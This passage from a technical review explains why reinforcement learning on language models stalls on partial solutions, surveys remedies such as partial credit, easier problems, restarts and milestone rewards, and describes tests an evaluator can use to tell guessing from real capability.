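*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory that is closer to the problem of guessing. It analyses how an output with a mediocre reward can slow the search for a better one. Reinforcement learning changes an output's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1, with starting probabilities of 1, 30 and 69 percent. The average reward is then −0.44, and the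 mediocre output's score rises about 26 times as fast as the best one's because the model produces it 30 times as often.

The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time. This is a plateau rather than a local optimum because the best output still has a positive advantage, but the best output has become so rare that its score hardly changes. A policy that guesses a hidden step could stall in the same way if it rarely works the step out.

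Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If π is the best output's starting probability, training takes time of at most order 1/π when the mediocre output gets the lowest reward, but at least order 1/π^(14/13) when it gets an intermediate reward. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as π shrinks. The theorem assumes that raising one output's score has no direct effect on the others. If the best and mediocre outputs have conflicting features, the policy may never reach the best one, and if their features are similar, the mediocre output may do no harm.

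They also tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the starting model met one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward could teach only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the starting model met each constraint about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, the model learned both constraints quickly with the half-point reward and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Starting probabilities alone therefore don't determine which reward is better.

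## What gets reinforcement learning past a plateau?

A model can learn from a reward only if some attempts score better than others. When every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every attempt matches the group's average, so the reward has no effect on the model. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only a KL penalty, if the developers use one, can change the model in that case.

If the model makes G attempts at a problem that it solves with probability p, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as

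p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is 0.8 percent at p = 0.5, 43 percent at p = 0.1 and 92 percent at p = 0.01. More attempts help only if p is above zero. At p = 0.01, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

Models have a success rate close to zero on many real training problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used mathematics set within 32 attempts each.

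Varied rewards aren't enough by themselves. A model that guesses between two answers gets them all the time, but learns little if the right intermediate step hardly raises its chance of success (a task-advantage ratio near 1). A remedy may therefore have to produce the first successes and also make the right step pay. The main remedies use different kinds of knowledge about the task:

| Remedy | What developers need |
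|---|---|
| Partial credit | A way to score incomplete answers |
| Easier problems | Problems the model sometimes solves, using the method the hard ones need |
| Restarts | Part of a correct solution, or a way to find where an attempt went wrong |
| Milestone rewards | A way to detect completed subgoals |

### Why more varied attempts aren't enough

A simpler approach is to make the model's attempts more varied so that one might succeed by chance. Qu and colleagues tested this on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 long attempts. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6 percent of these problems. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, did no better, and neither did loosening the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare token. Both changes made the model's output increasingly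 random.

One experiment also rewarded pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time therefore gets about 120 times as much weight as one it solves half of the time. But this weight multiplies a gradient that is still zero if no attempt succeeds. In the experiment, models trained with larger values of k solved fewer hard problems than models trained the ordinary way.

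In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found the same limit with methods designed for rare rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on path-star graphs with ten branches and ten-node paths. Unlike in the supervised experiments, the model could write out its reasoning before giving the path, but it earned no reward with any of four methods.

A model that could follow any branch correctly but chose one at random would succeed 10 percent of the time, so about 41 percent of groups of five attempts, the size used here, would contain at least one success. The reward was zero, so the model had not reached even this partial solution.

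The first method was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that provides no training signal when every attempt fails. The second, VinePPO, scores a reasoning step by how much the model's success rate changes between continuing from just before the step and continuing from just after it. If both rates are zero, the step gets no credit.

Progress Rewards makes the same comparison but lets another model, called the prover, write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve about 65 or 85 percent of the hard graphs. With these provers, 50 to 60 percent of the steps got positive or negative credit, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the prover and the trained model were too different for the credit to be useful.

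The fourth method rewards the model when at least one of several attempts succeeds. On smaller graphs, where Dr. GRPO worked, this method gave failed attempts such large negative weights that the output again became repetitive. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition but didn't lead to any successes. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches and three-node paths, where the starting model was already right about 20 percent of the time.

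### Credit for partly correct programs

Programming problems are well suited to partial credit because a program can pass some tests and fail others. The stalled run in *RL Grokking Recipe* used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. The model had to write sorting programs in a language the researchers had invented. For example, a program might have to accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128).

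Rewarding the share of tests passed led to a plateau with almost no complete programs. This partial credit produced another partial solution, because a program can pass many tests without implementing the rule that the puzzle requires. For instance, if the correct program rejects half of the test robots, a program that rejects all of them passes half of the tests.

The partly trained model was still a better starting point than the original, which had no successes to learn from. After the researchers switched to a reward for passing every test, fewer than 1 percent of its attempts succeeded for about 450 steps. Then it quickly learned to solve nearly every puzzle. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one success every 13 steps.

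Partial credit gives an incomplete program that passes 12 tests a higher reward than one that passes 11. The pass-or-fail reward reinforces only complete programs, which probably explains why switching to it helped.

A simple calculation shows how steady learning can produce a long flat stretch and a sudden jump. Suppose a policy has only two kinds of output, complete and incomplete programs, and produces a complete one with probability p. With large groups, GRPO widens the gap between their scores at a rate of √(p(1 − p)), and p changes at p(1 − p) times that rate:

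dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The success rate takes about 180 units of time to rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, and only about 20 more to reach 50 percent. A curve of the success rate doesn't distinguish this kind of growth from a sudden discovery. The paper describes the jump as the discovery of a key strategy, which may also have happened.

The researchers shortened the plateau by adding the model's earlier successes to later groups, though training then took longer to converge. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete program. Partial credit is therefore a useful start only if it brings the model close enough to find complete solutions.

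### Easier problems that need the same method

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to learn the hard graphs without changing the training algorithm, by making half of the training examples easier graphs with five branches and five-node paths. A model trained on both kinds solved about 85 percent of the hard graphs. A model trained only on the easier ones solved about 65 percent, so much of the benefit came from transfer.

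Two other sets of easy graphs didn't help. With five branches but only two-node paths, the model could find the answer by looking up one edge, and it never learned to go back and try another branch. With two branches and five-node paths, it often explored two branches and then answered, even when the graph had ten. In both cases, the reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the examples and none of the hard half. So an average of 0.5 can come from solving half of the problems every time, as well as from guessing between two answers on all of them.

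Combining all three easy sets with the hard graphs raised the reward to 1. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend this when developers don't know which easy problems will help. Their evidence comes from one small model and one task, and the method still needs some problems that the model can solve at the start.

Practice problems of similar difficulty can differ in how well they prepare a model for a target task. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes another way to prepare a model for the tape puzzles. After some basic puzzles, the model practised either matching more general patterns or reading the colors as binary numbers. The two sets were about equally hard, but only the pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success on the target puzzles.

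Mixing in easy problems can hinder learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues combined 256 hard mathematics problems with 256 that the model initially solved about 30 percent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on them alone. Problems with a starting success rate of about 60 percent helped even less. The researchers attribute this to the interference that Schaul and colleagues described.

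They then trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning according to the main text, but slowed it according to a figure caption. Both easy problems had similar starting success rates, so the difference in their effects came from their content.

The graph and mathematics results are compatible if mixing in other problems helps only when the same method solves them all. The same search works on graphs of every size, but two mathematics problems may have little in common. The advice to mix in everything available would then apply only to some tasks.

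### Why gaps in difficulty matter

*On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which all problems need the same method and differ only in length. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) The prompt lists L operations, and the model applies them in order, writing the new state after each one. The reward depends only on the last state. The model already knows how to carry out each operation but has to learn the latent step, which is finding the next operation in the prompt.

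Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of a state that no listed operation would produce. If there are d possible states, then, under the paper's conditions,

expected reward ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d)·Δ^L

and the gradient for the attention weights is proportional to

Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The factor Δ^L makes the gradient tiny for long problems. At Δ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.03 for five operations and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 45. Δ itself also starts smaller in longer problems, because attention is initially spread evenly over more operations.

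Huang and colleagues proved that an outcome reward can teach this model to solve problems up to a certain length. Beyond twice that length, the reward starts at the guessing level of 1/d and the gradient is exponentially small. The model earns rewards, but almost all are for lucky guesses. Supervised training on every step still works on these longer problems.

For any length L, the gradient formula is largest at Δ = L/(L + 1), where the model solves about 40 percent of problems if they have five operations, or 37 percent if they have 45. The signal is therefore strongest for problems that the model sometimes solves but has not mastered, which is the "edge of competence" in the title.

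Suppose training mixes problems of several lengths, each R times the previous one. The model uses the same attention weights for all of them, so learning short problems also raises Δ for longer ones. The gradient from the short problems shrinks as Δ approaches 1. If R is moderate, the next length begins to provide a useful gradient before this happens, and progress continues steadily.

When R is large, the model solves the short problems almost completely before the next length provides any useful gradient. Training on the short problems still improves the attention weights, but very slowly, and the reward for longer problems stays near the guessing level for a long time before it suddenly rises. According to the theorem, this plateau is longer than the one for moderate R by at least a factor that grows as a power of d.

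The researchers tested this with a one-layer transformer. When they trained it on one length at a time, it learned tasks with five operations but stalled on tasks with 15 and 45. When they mixed all three lengths, learning each length helped it learn the next. When they mixed only lengths 5 and 35, the reward for 35 stayed near zero for the whole run, even though 35 is shorter than 45. These experiments used operations whose order doesn't affect the result, a case that the theorem excludes.

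A revised version of the paper adds tests in which language models multiply two N-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 percent accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three or four digits, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when trained only on five digits. Training on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits led to gradual progress up to the hardest problems. When the mixture included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero.

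The comparison is less clear for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The smoother mixture stopped at ten digits and the uneven one at 18, so their longest problems differed both in length and in how far they were from the next-easiest ones. Huang and colleagues also point out that real problems can be hard because they need rare skills, not just more steps. Adding intermediate lengths wouldn't supply those skills.

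### Restarting partway through a solution

If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes ten steps in a row once in 1,024 attempts. Starting it after the seventh step raises this to one in eight. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success rises from 0.8 percent to 66 percent.

Qu and colleagues took these starting points from solutions written by people. For each hard problem, they tested several prefixes (opening portions) of the solution and chose the shortest that allowed Qwen3-4B-Instruct to succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without a prefix. They rewarded the model for its own continuations and never trained it to reproduce the prefix.

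After training, the model solved 10 percent more of the hard problems without a prefix than a model given standard training, measured by pass@16. Its first-attempt accuracy on competition problems outside the training set rose from 48 percent before training to as much as 58 percent.

A prefix can also come from a model's own rare successes. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct attempt for each problem, then cut it at three random points, 40 to 80 percent of the way through. The strongest alternative was to fine-tune the model on the correct attempts before reinforcement learning. Training with prefixes reached the same reward with half the computation, including the initial search, and its final accuracy on the original training problems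 was more than 45 percentage points higher.

On several problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then rose sharply. The model could already complete the final step when given the idea, but it rarely managed the latent step of producing the idea. A prefix that contains the idea therefore lets the model practise only the final step, and it still has to learn the latent step to solve the original problem.

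Both groups found that such learning transfers. Setlur and colleagues trained one model only on problems with prefixes, and it improved on the same problems without them, though more slowly when all the prefixes were very long. The model also didn't just copy the strategy in the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned a particular theorem, but the model used that theorem less over time and increasingly chose another approach, which it had used in under 2 percent of its early attempts.

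Qu and colleagues suggest that transfer happens because models often go back over earlier steps. A model given a prefix may restate or check it, which brings the model closer to what it would write without help. When they told the model not to repeat any of the prefix, it solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them.

Transfer also depends on how the prefix relates to the target problem. Setlur and colleagues placed a different problem and its solution before the target problem. When the two problems were related, pass@4 on the target reached 63 percent, compared with 18 percent for standard training on the target alone. Unrelated problems gave no such advantage.

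*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a known solution. The model finds the first mistake in one of its failed attempts, restarts just before it and tries several new continuations. Training then changes only the probabilities of the text after the restart. The method consistently outperformed GRPO across ten reasoning benchmarks and learned two to three times as fast on a programming benchmark.

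The method depends on how well the model locates its mistakes. Restarts from error-free text led to a correct answer nearly twice as often as restarts from text that already contained an error. In the paper's theory, a perfect locator reduces the number of samples needed for an update by a factor of 1/q², where q is the share of reasoning states at which a better next step exists. If q is 10 percent, an update needs a hundredth as many samples. But a next step counts as better only if the model succeeds more often after it, so the model can't learn anything if every continuation fails.

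Restarts are also easier for written reasoning than for agents that act in an environment. A developer can give a model the first half of a proof again, but an agent may have already changed files or web pages. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for assigning credit to individual steps, Zhang (2026) stresses that feeding the earlier text back to the model doesn't restore the environment. A true restart also needs a saved copy of the environment.

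### Rewards for milestones

An agent can be rewarded for subgoals as it reaches them, without a restart. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Under GRPO, 39 to 47 percent of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up or heating an object, but received no reward because they didn't complete the task.

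The BEACON method divides each attempt at its milestones. Each action that leads to a milestone gets a reward, which shrinks by 5 percent for every step between the two, so an action ten steps before a milestone gets about 60 percent of the full amount. The method compares this reward with those in other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake doesn't reduce the credit for a good early action. It then adds the usual GRPO advantage for the final outcome.

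With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, BEACON solved 92.9 percent of the tasks that need more than seven actions, compared with 53.5 percent for GRPO. BEACON solved only 87.0 percent of medium-length tasks, so length isn't the only thing that makes these tasks hard.

| Training method | Success on all ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% |
| Half of the milestones missing | 82.8% |
| Milestones at random positions | 74.2% |
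| GRPO | 72.8% |
| Milestone rewards without the final outcome | 23.4% |

Random milestones were hardly better than GRPO, so most of the gain came from knowing which events matter. In ALFWorld, a program can detect these events from changes in the state of objects, but many tasks have no such record of progress.

When BEACON was trained without the final outcome, its success rate fell far below GRPO's. Wang and colleagues explain that training can then reinforce actions that reach a milestone but make the whole task fail. Partial credit led to a partial solution here, as it did with the programs that passed some of their tests. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where milestones align more closely with the goal, the agent still succeeded 67.9 percent of the time without the final outcome, compared with 56.8 percent for GRPO and 75.6 percent for full BEACON.

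## How can an evaluator tell that a model is stuck on a partial solution?

A success rate doesn't show which step of a task a model is failing, so an evaluator has to test the steps separately. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its written reasoning or its weights, so a sensible order is:

1. Compute the partial-solution score and compare the model's score with it.
2. Give the model the correct z and score the final step.
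3. Ask the model for z alone.
4. Check whether the wrong answers would be right for another value of z.
5. Swap the part of the input that determines z.
6. Edit a written intermediate step and see whether the answer follows.
7. Probe or patch the model's internal activations.

### Two models with almost the same score

Take a version of the clothing task with four pictures instead of two. Two digits determine which picture counts, so z has four equally likely values, and the answer is one of ten equally common classes. Model A names garments with 96 percent accuracy but picks a picture at random. It scores

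0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 31.5%

Model B finds the right picture 55 percent of the time but names garments with only 50 percent accuracy. It scores

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 32%

In both sums, the last term covers cases where the model uses the wrong picture but happens to answer correctly.

A model that guesses z and performs the final step perfectly would score 32.5 percent, so either model could be guessing. On a test with 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points. An evaluator would need about 70,000 questions per model before the half-point difference was twice its standard error. The other tests separate the models easily:

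| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole task | 31.5% | 32% |
| Final step with the correct z supplied | 96% | 50% |
| Accuracy on z alone | 25% | 55% |
| Wrong answers that fit another picture | 96% | 46% |
| Score after swapping the digits between images | 31.5% | 20% |

A score close to what a model would get by guessing the latent step is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't prove that the model is stuck on a partial solution. Calculating that score requires knowing what the latent step is and how many values it can take, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

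*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with a prompt that gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model has to infer a birth year from these. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3 percent. When the prompt included background text, no model reliably beat this, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training. Without background text, every model scored at least 99 percent on the one-step version, but only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent on the two-step version. A score of 50 percent is still ambiguous, because a model could get it by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest (0.25 + 0.75/3), or by always ruling out one wrong year and guessing between the other two.

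Allowing several attempts can hide a guess. If Model A picks a new picture at random each time, it gives the right answer at least once in eight attempts on about 92 percent of images. If it always picks the same picture, extra attempts hardly help. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared when they compared models using the same prompts, data and number of attempts. They also point out that requiring valid reasoning as well as a right answer can change the conclusion. If Model A had to choose the right picture and name it correctly, its score on one attempt would fall from 31.5 to 24 percent.

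### Supplying the intermediate answer

If the evaluator tells the models which picture counts, Model A scores 96 percent and Model B 50 percent. Twenty questions are usually enough to see a difference this large. The result also makes it possible to estimate how often each model finds z by itself. Let s be the score on the whole task, a the accuracy with z supplied, and C the number of answer classes. The share of cases in which the model finds z is then

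r = (s − 1/C) / (a − 1/C)

This gives 0.215/0.86 = 25 percent for Model A and 0.22/0.40 = 55 percent for Model B. The formula assumes that the final step works equally well whether the model finds z or receives it, and that a wrong z leads to the right answer only by chance.

A model may not understand a hint in an unfamiliar form, such as an arrow pointing to a picture. In the clothing task, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using images where all four pictures show the same class of garment. Any choice of z then leads to the right answer, so the score measures only the final step.

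For an agent that answers questions by searching documents, finding the right documents is a hidden step. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 answered 14.58 percent of questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 93.49 percent when it was given all the relevant documents. Qwen3-32B reached 83.25 percent with the documents supplied, so both models could usually do the final step. But the search engine also limits what an agent can find, so GPT-4.1's lower score with search doesn't show that training left it on a partial solution.

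The evaluator should keep the same model when supplying z. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), accuracy rose from 59.5 to 87.5 percent with the right evidence, but GPT-4o, rather than the agent's own model, wrote the answers in that test. As the paper points out, the 28-point gain therefore reflects both the better evidence and the change of model.

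### Asking for the intermediate answer alone

When asked directly, Model A names the right picture 25 percent of the time, which is chance, and Model B does so 55 percent of the time. These figures match the estimates from the formula. If a model finds z much more often when asked than the formula's estimate, it can do the latent step, but in the full task it either skips that step or doesn't use the result.

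Models commonly fail questions that combine two facts even when they can answer each part separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes 20 such questions, with the two parts of each also asked separately. Three language models with between one and two billion weights each correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 first parts and all of the second parts, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions.

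Larger models have the same problem when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact needed. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the same models correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps. A model's ability to combine facts can therefore depend on whether it reads or recalls them, so an evaluator should test both parts of a task in the same setting as the whole task.

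*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", with 100,000 possible friends. For people left out of the training on combined questions, the models nearly always failed, even when they could name the person's friend and give that friend's birthday.

Passing both separate tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the whole task. Failing the test of z alone can also mislead, because a network trained only to name garments can't name a location. Evaluating such a network requires one of the tests that don't ask for z.

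### What the wrong answers look like

An evaluator can check whether each wrong answer matches one of the other three pictures, without running the model again. About 96 percent of Model A's wrong answers do, compared with 46 percent of Model B's and a baseline of 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) for random wrong answers. So when Model A is wrong, it has usually named a garment correctly but from the wrong picture. The figures for the two models assume that a model that misnames a garment is equally likely to choose any of the other nine classes.

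The baseline depends heavily on the number of classes. With only two classes, a wrong answer would match at least one of the other three pictures 87.5 percent of the time by chance, so a match would be weak evidence. The factored accuracy that Saha and colleagues used in *Alchemy* follows the same principle by separating two errors, naming the wrong stone in the right group and choosing the wrong group.

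*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models solving simple logic problems tended to guess at random among the possible conclusions when the prompt also contained irrelevant chains of statements. A three-layer transformer trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy.

Wrong answers can also show that a model skipped the final step instead of the latent one. The typical error in the 20 combined questions was to give the intermediate answer, z. For example, a model might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

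Search agents leave a record of what they read, so an evaluator can trace each wrong answer to the step that failed. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes five failed runs traced by hand. In three, the correct source never appeared in the search results. In the fourth, the results included it, but the agent opened other pages. In the fifth, the agent read a passage that contained the answer, "red", but answered "white".

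Error totals across many agents can hide differences between them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classifies 3,273 errors by agents that search document collections. In 35.7 percent of them, the agent had the wrong document, and in 28.8 percent it had the right page but gave the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find the right document on 21.4 percent of all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on only 4.0 percent, and more often misread the right page. GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer 48.2 percent of the time. Better search would help these three agents by very different amounts.

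Such categories don't fully explain why a model fails. In the study of long searches, some answers counted as reasoning failures were right but had the wrong formatting or capitalisation. An evaluator should read a sample of the errors before deciding which step the model lacks.

### Swapping the input that determines z

The evaluator can measure whether a model uses the digits by swapping them between images and leaving the pictures in place. This is Sahasrabudhe's shuffle gap, measured in accuracy instead of loss. Model A still scores 31.5 percent against the original labels, while Model B falls to 20 percent, the score it would get by guessing z. The test doesn't require the model to understand a hint or name z.

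Researchers often run a cruder test on models that answer questions about images, in which they remove the whole image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models answered 40 to 69 percent of basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. The drop shows that the models used the image, but not which parts of it they used. Model A would also fail without its pictures, even though it ignores the digits.

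A better test changes only the detail that determines the answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test that replaces the object being asked about with a different one, so the right answer is always no. Six models still answered yes in 27 to 63 percent of cases.

*PSF-Med* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. It replaces a patient's image with one from another patient and records whether the answer changes. Some answers should stay the same, because two patients can have the same condition. In the four-picture task, a random swap leaves z the same a quarter of the time. An evaluator who knows the correct answers can avoid this problem by swapping only between examples with different values of z.

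If two parts of the input both determine z, a model may rely on only one of them, and swapping the other then has no effect. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model is guessing. An evaluator can also make the reverse error, because a model may react to the digits without having learned what they mean. A swap then changes its answers but not its average score, so it helps to record both.

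### Editing a written step

If a model writes z before its answer, the evaluator can change z and ask for the answer again. This works best when a fixed rule turns z into the answer, because each edit then has one correct result. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks of this kind. In one, a model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer and then adds up the points. Changing an item from true to false should change the grade by a known amount.

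The study tested twelve models with their built-in reasoning switched off. On the fact-checking task, a model's answer agreed with its own written step about 72 percent of the time on average, but it agreed both before and after the step was edited only about 49 percent of the time. The gap was around 20 points on three of the four tasks and about 7 on the fourth. Agreement between a written step and an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the step.

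A model can ignore an edit without lacking an ability. On a task in which models traced a short program before predicting its output, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, made predictions that matched its own trace 74 percent of the time, but they matched both before and after the edit only 16 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller for the smallest Qwen model, from 26 to 13 percent. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out the output directly from the program, which was still in the prompt. Such a model may reasonably use the program instead of the edited trace.

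Part of the gap came from the final step. Most of the gap disappeared when the models passed the written step to a program that applied the rule for them, while stronger instructions to follow the written step helped only a little. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so a test that only inserts errors can overestimate how much a correction would help.

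A model can change its answer to match an edited step without having worked out z. If Model A wrote down a random picture and then named the garment in it, its answers would follow almost every edit. The test only measures whether the answer depends on the written step, so the evaluator still has to check whether the step is right.

It's important to count all the answers, including those that were wrong before the edit. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how much difference this makes. Let C be 1 if the original answer is right, and A be 1 if the answer changes correctly after the edit. Keeping only the originally correct answers changes the result by

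Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the original problems right, and follows the edit in 90 percent of those cases but only 60 percent of the others. It follows the edit in 78 percent of all cases, but an evaluator who discards the problems it originally got wrong will report 90 percent. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points for the model GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 percent of that gap, since the model did better on shorter problems both before and after the edit, but the rest is unexplained.

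### Looking inside the model

An evaluator with access to the weights can use linear probes to check whether the activations contain z. This is useful when the model can't name z or the evaluator can't isolate the input that determines it. But a probe may find information that the model never uses, such as the digits in the stalled clothing networks. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises evidence that language models often retrieve the right intermediate fact in a two-step question and then fail to use it in later layers.

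*Structured but Silent* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. It used probes on the activations of four language models to identify which abilities a user's request would require, but did not test whether the models relied on this information when choosing tools. Testing this would require changing the activations and observing what the model does next.

Baherwani and colleagues used attention patching on Pythia, but this method needs a later checkpoint that already has the ability, which an evaluator with a single stalled model doesn't have. The evaluator might instead copy activations from an example with a different z. If the answer changes to the one that fits the new z, the copied activations carry z in a form that the model uses. This works only if the model computes z at least some of the time.

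### How many training runs are enough?

A developer who can repeat the training has another way to tell bad luck from inability. If each run has a 30 percent chance of leaving the plateau in the time available, a single run fails 70 percent of the time, but eight independent runs all fail only 5.8 percent of the time (0.7⁸). It takes 13 runs to bring this below 1 percent. Eight failures in a row are therefore fairly strong evidence against a success rate of 30 percent, but only weak evidence against a rate of 10 percent, at which they would happen 43 percent of the time.

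Successes need the same caution. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), runs with the same code, data and settings either learned most kinds of equation or stalled. With one version of the method, six of eight runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 97 percent. An average score over all eight would describe neither the successful runs nor the stalled ones, so the paper also reports a separate average for the successful runs, which was 0.83.

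An evaluator can detect a stall within a single run by breaking down the solved equations by problem type. In the stalled runs, at least 85 percent of the solved equations came from the easiest class. In the successful runs, about 10 percent came from that class, and 20 to 25 percent came from each of four harder classes.

Repeating the experiment with larger networks helps identify a real limit. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the networks were. Highly successful runs first appeared with three layers. Consistent failure across many seeds and widths, followed by success at a greater depth, is much better evidence of a limit than one failed run. But most evaluators receive only a finished model and can't repeat its training.

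### What a brief fine-tune or a hint reveals

An evaluator can still train the finished model a little further. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training. They propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb from the new examples:

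EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

The sum is the total loss on n examples, each measured just before the model trains on it. The second term is the loss that the finished model, with weights θ*, would have on n new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, so its loss is 2 bits per question. If it learns the task after ten examples and then makes no errors, it has absorbed about 20 bits. If its loss instead stays an average of 1 bit above the final level for 20,000 examples, it has absorbed 20,000 bits. Training probably brought out an existing ability in the first case and taught a new one in the second.

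Experiments support the distinction between bringing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. *Bits That Count* reports that the first takes orders of magnitude less information than the second to reach the same level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many weights training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, which is still a tiny share of a language model.

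These results don't exactly fit a model on a plateau, which may lack the full ability but still be able to learn it. The stalled clothing networks, for example, couldn't yet compare the digits but learned to with much longer training. A brief fine-tune on the same graded answers would probably have failed, because it provides the same weak signal as the original training. Quick success is therefore strong evidence of a hidden ability, but failure doesn't show that the model couldn't learn with more time or better feedback. Fine-tuning on z itself is more informative because it provides the missing feedback directly.

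Fine-tuning can also teach the partial solution. A model whose score on the four-picture task rises from 10 to 31.5 percent may have learned only to name garments. Donoway and colleagues likewise warn that learning the answer format can cause rapid early improvement without adding a new ability. The evaluator should compare the score after fine-tuning with both the score before it and the partial-solution score.

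Fine-tuning a weak model can also help forecast what stronger models will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied language models that did no better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt. They described accuracy as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is roughly the chance level, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models began to show the ability, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. By extrapolating this trend back to the few examples in a prompt, the researchers predicted E to within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks where they already knew the answer. In some cases, the forecast held for models trained with four times as much computation. Fine-tuning also raised the floor B, which they attribute mostly to models learning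 simple features of the data.

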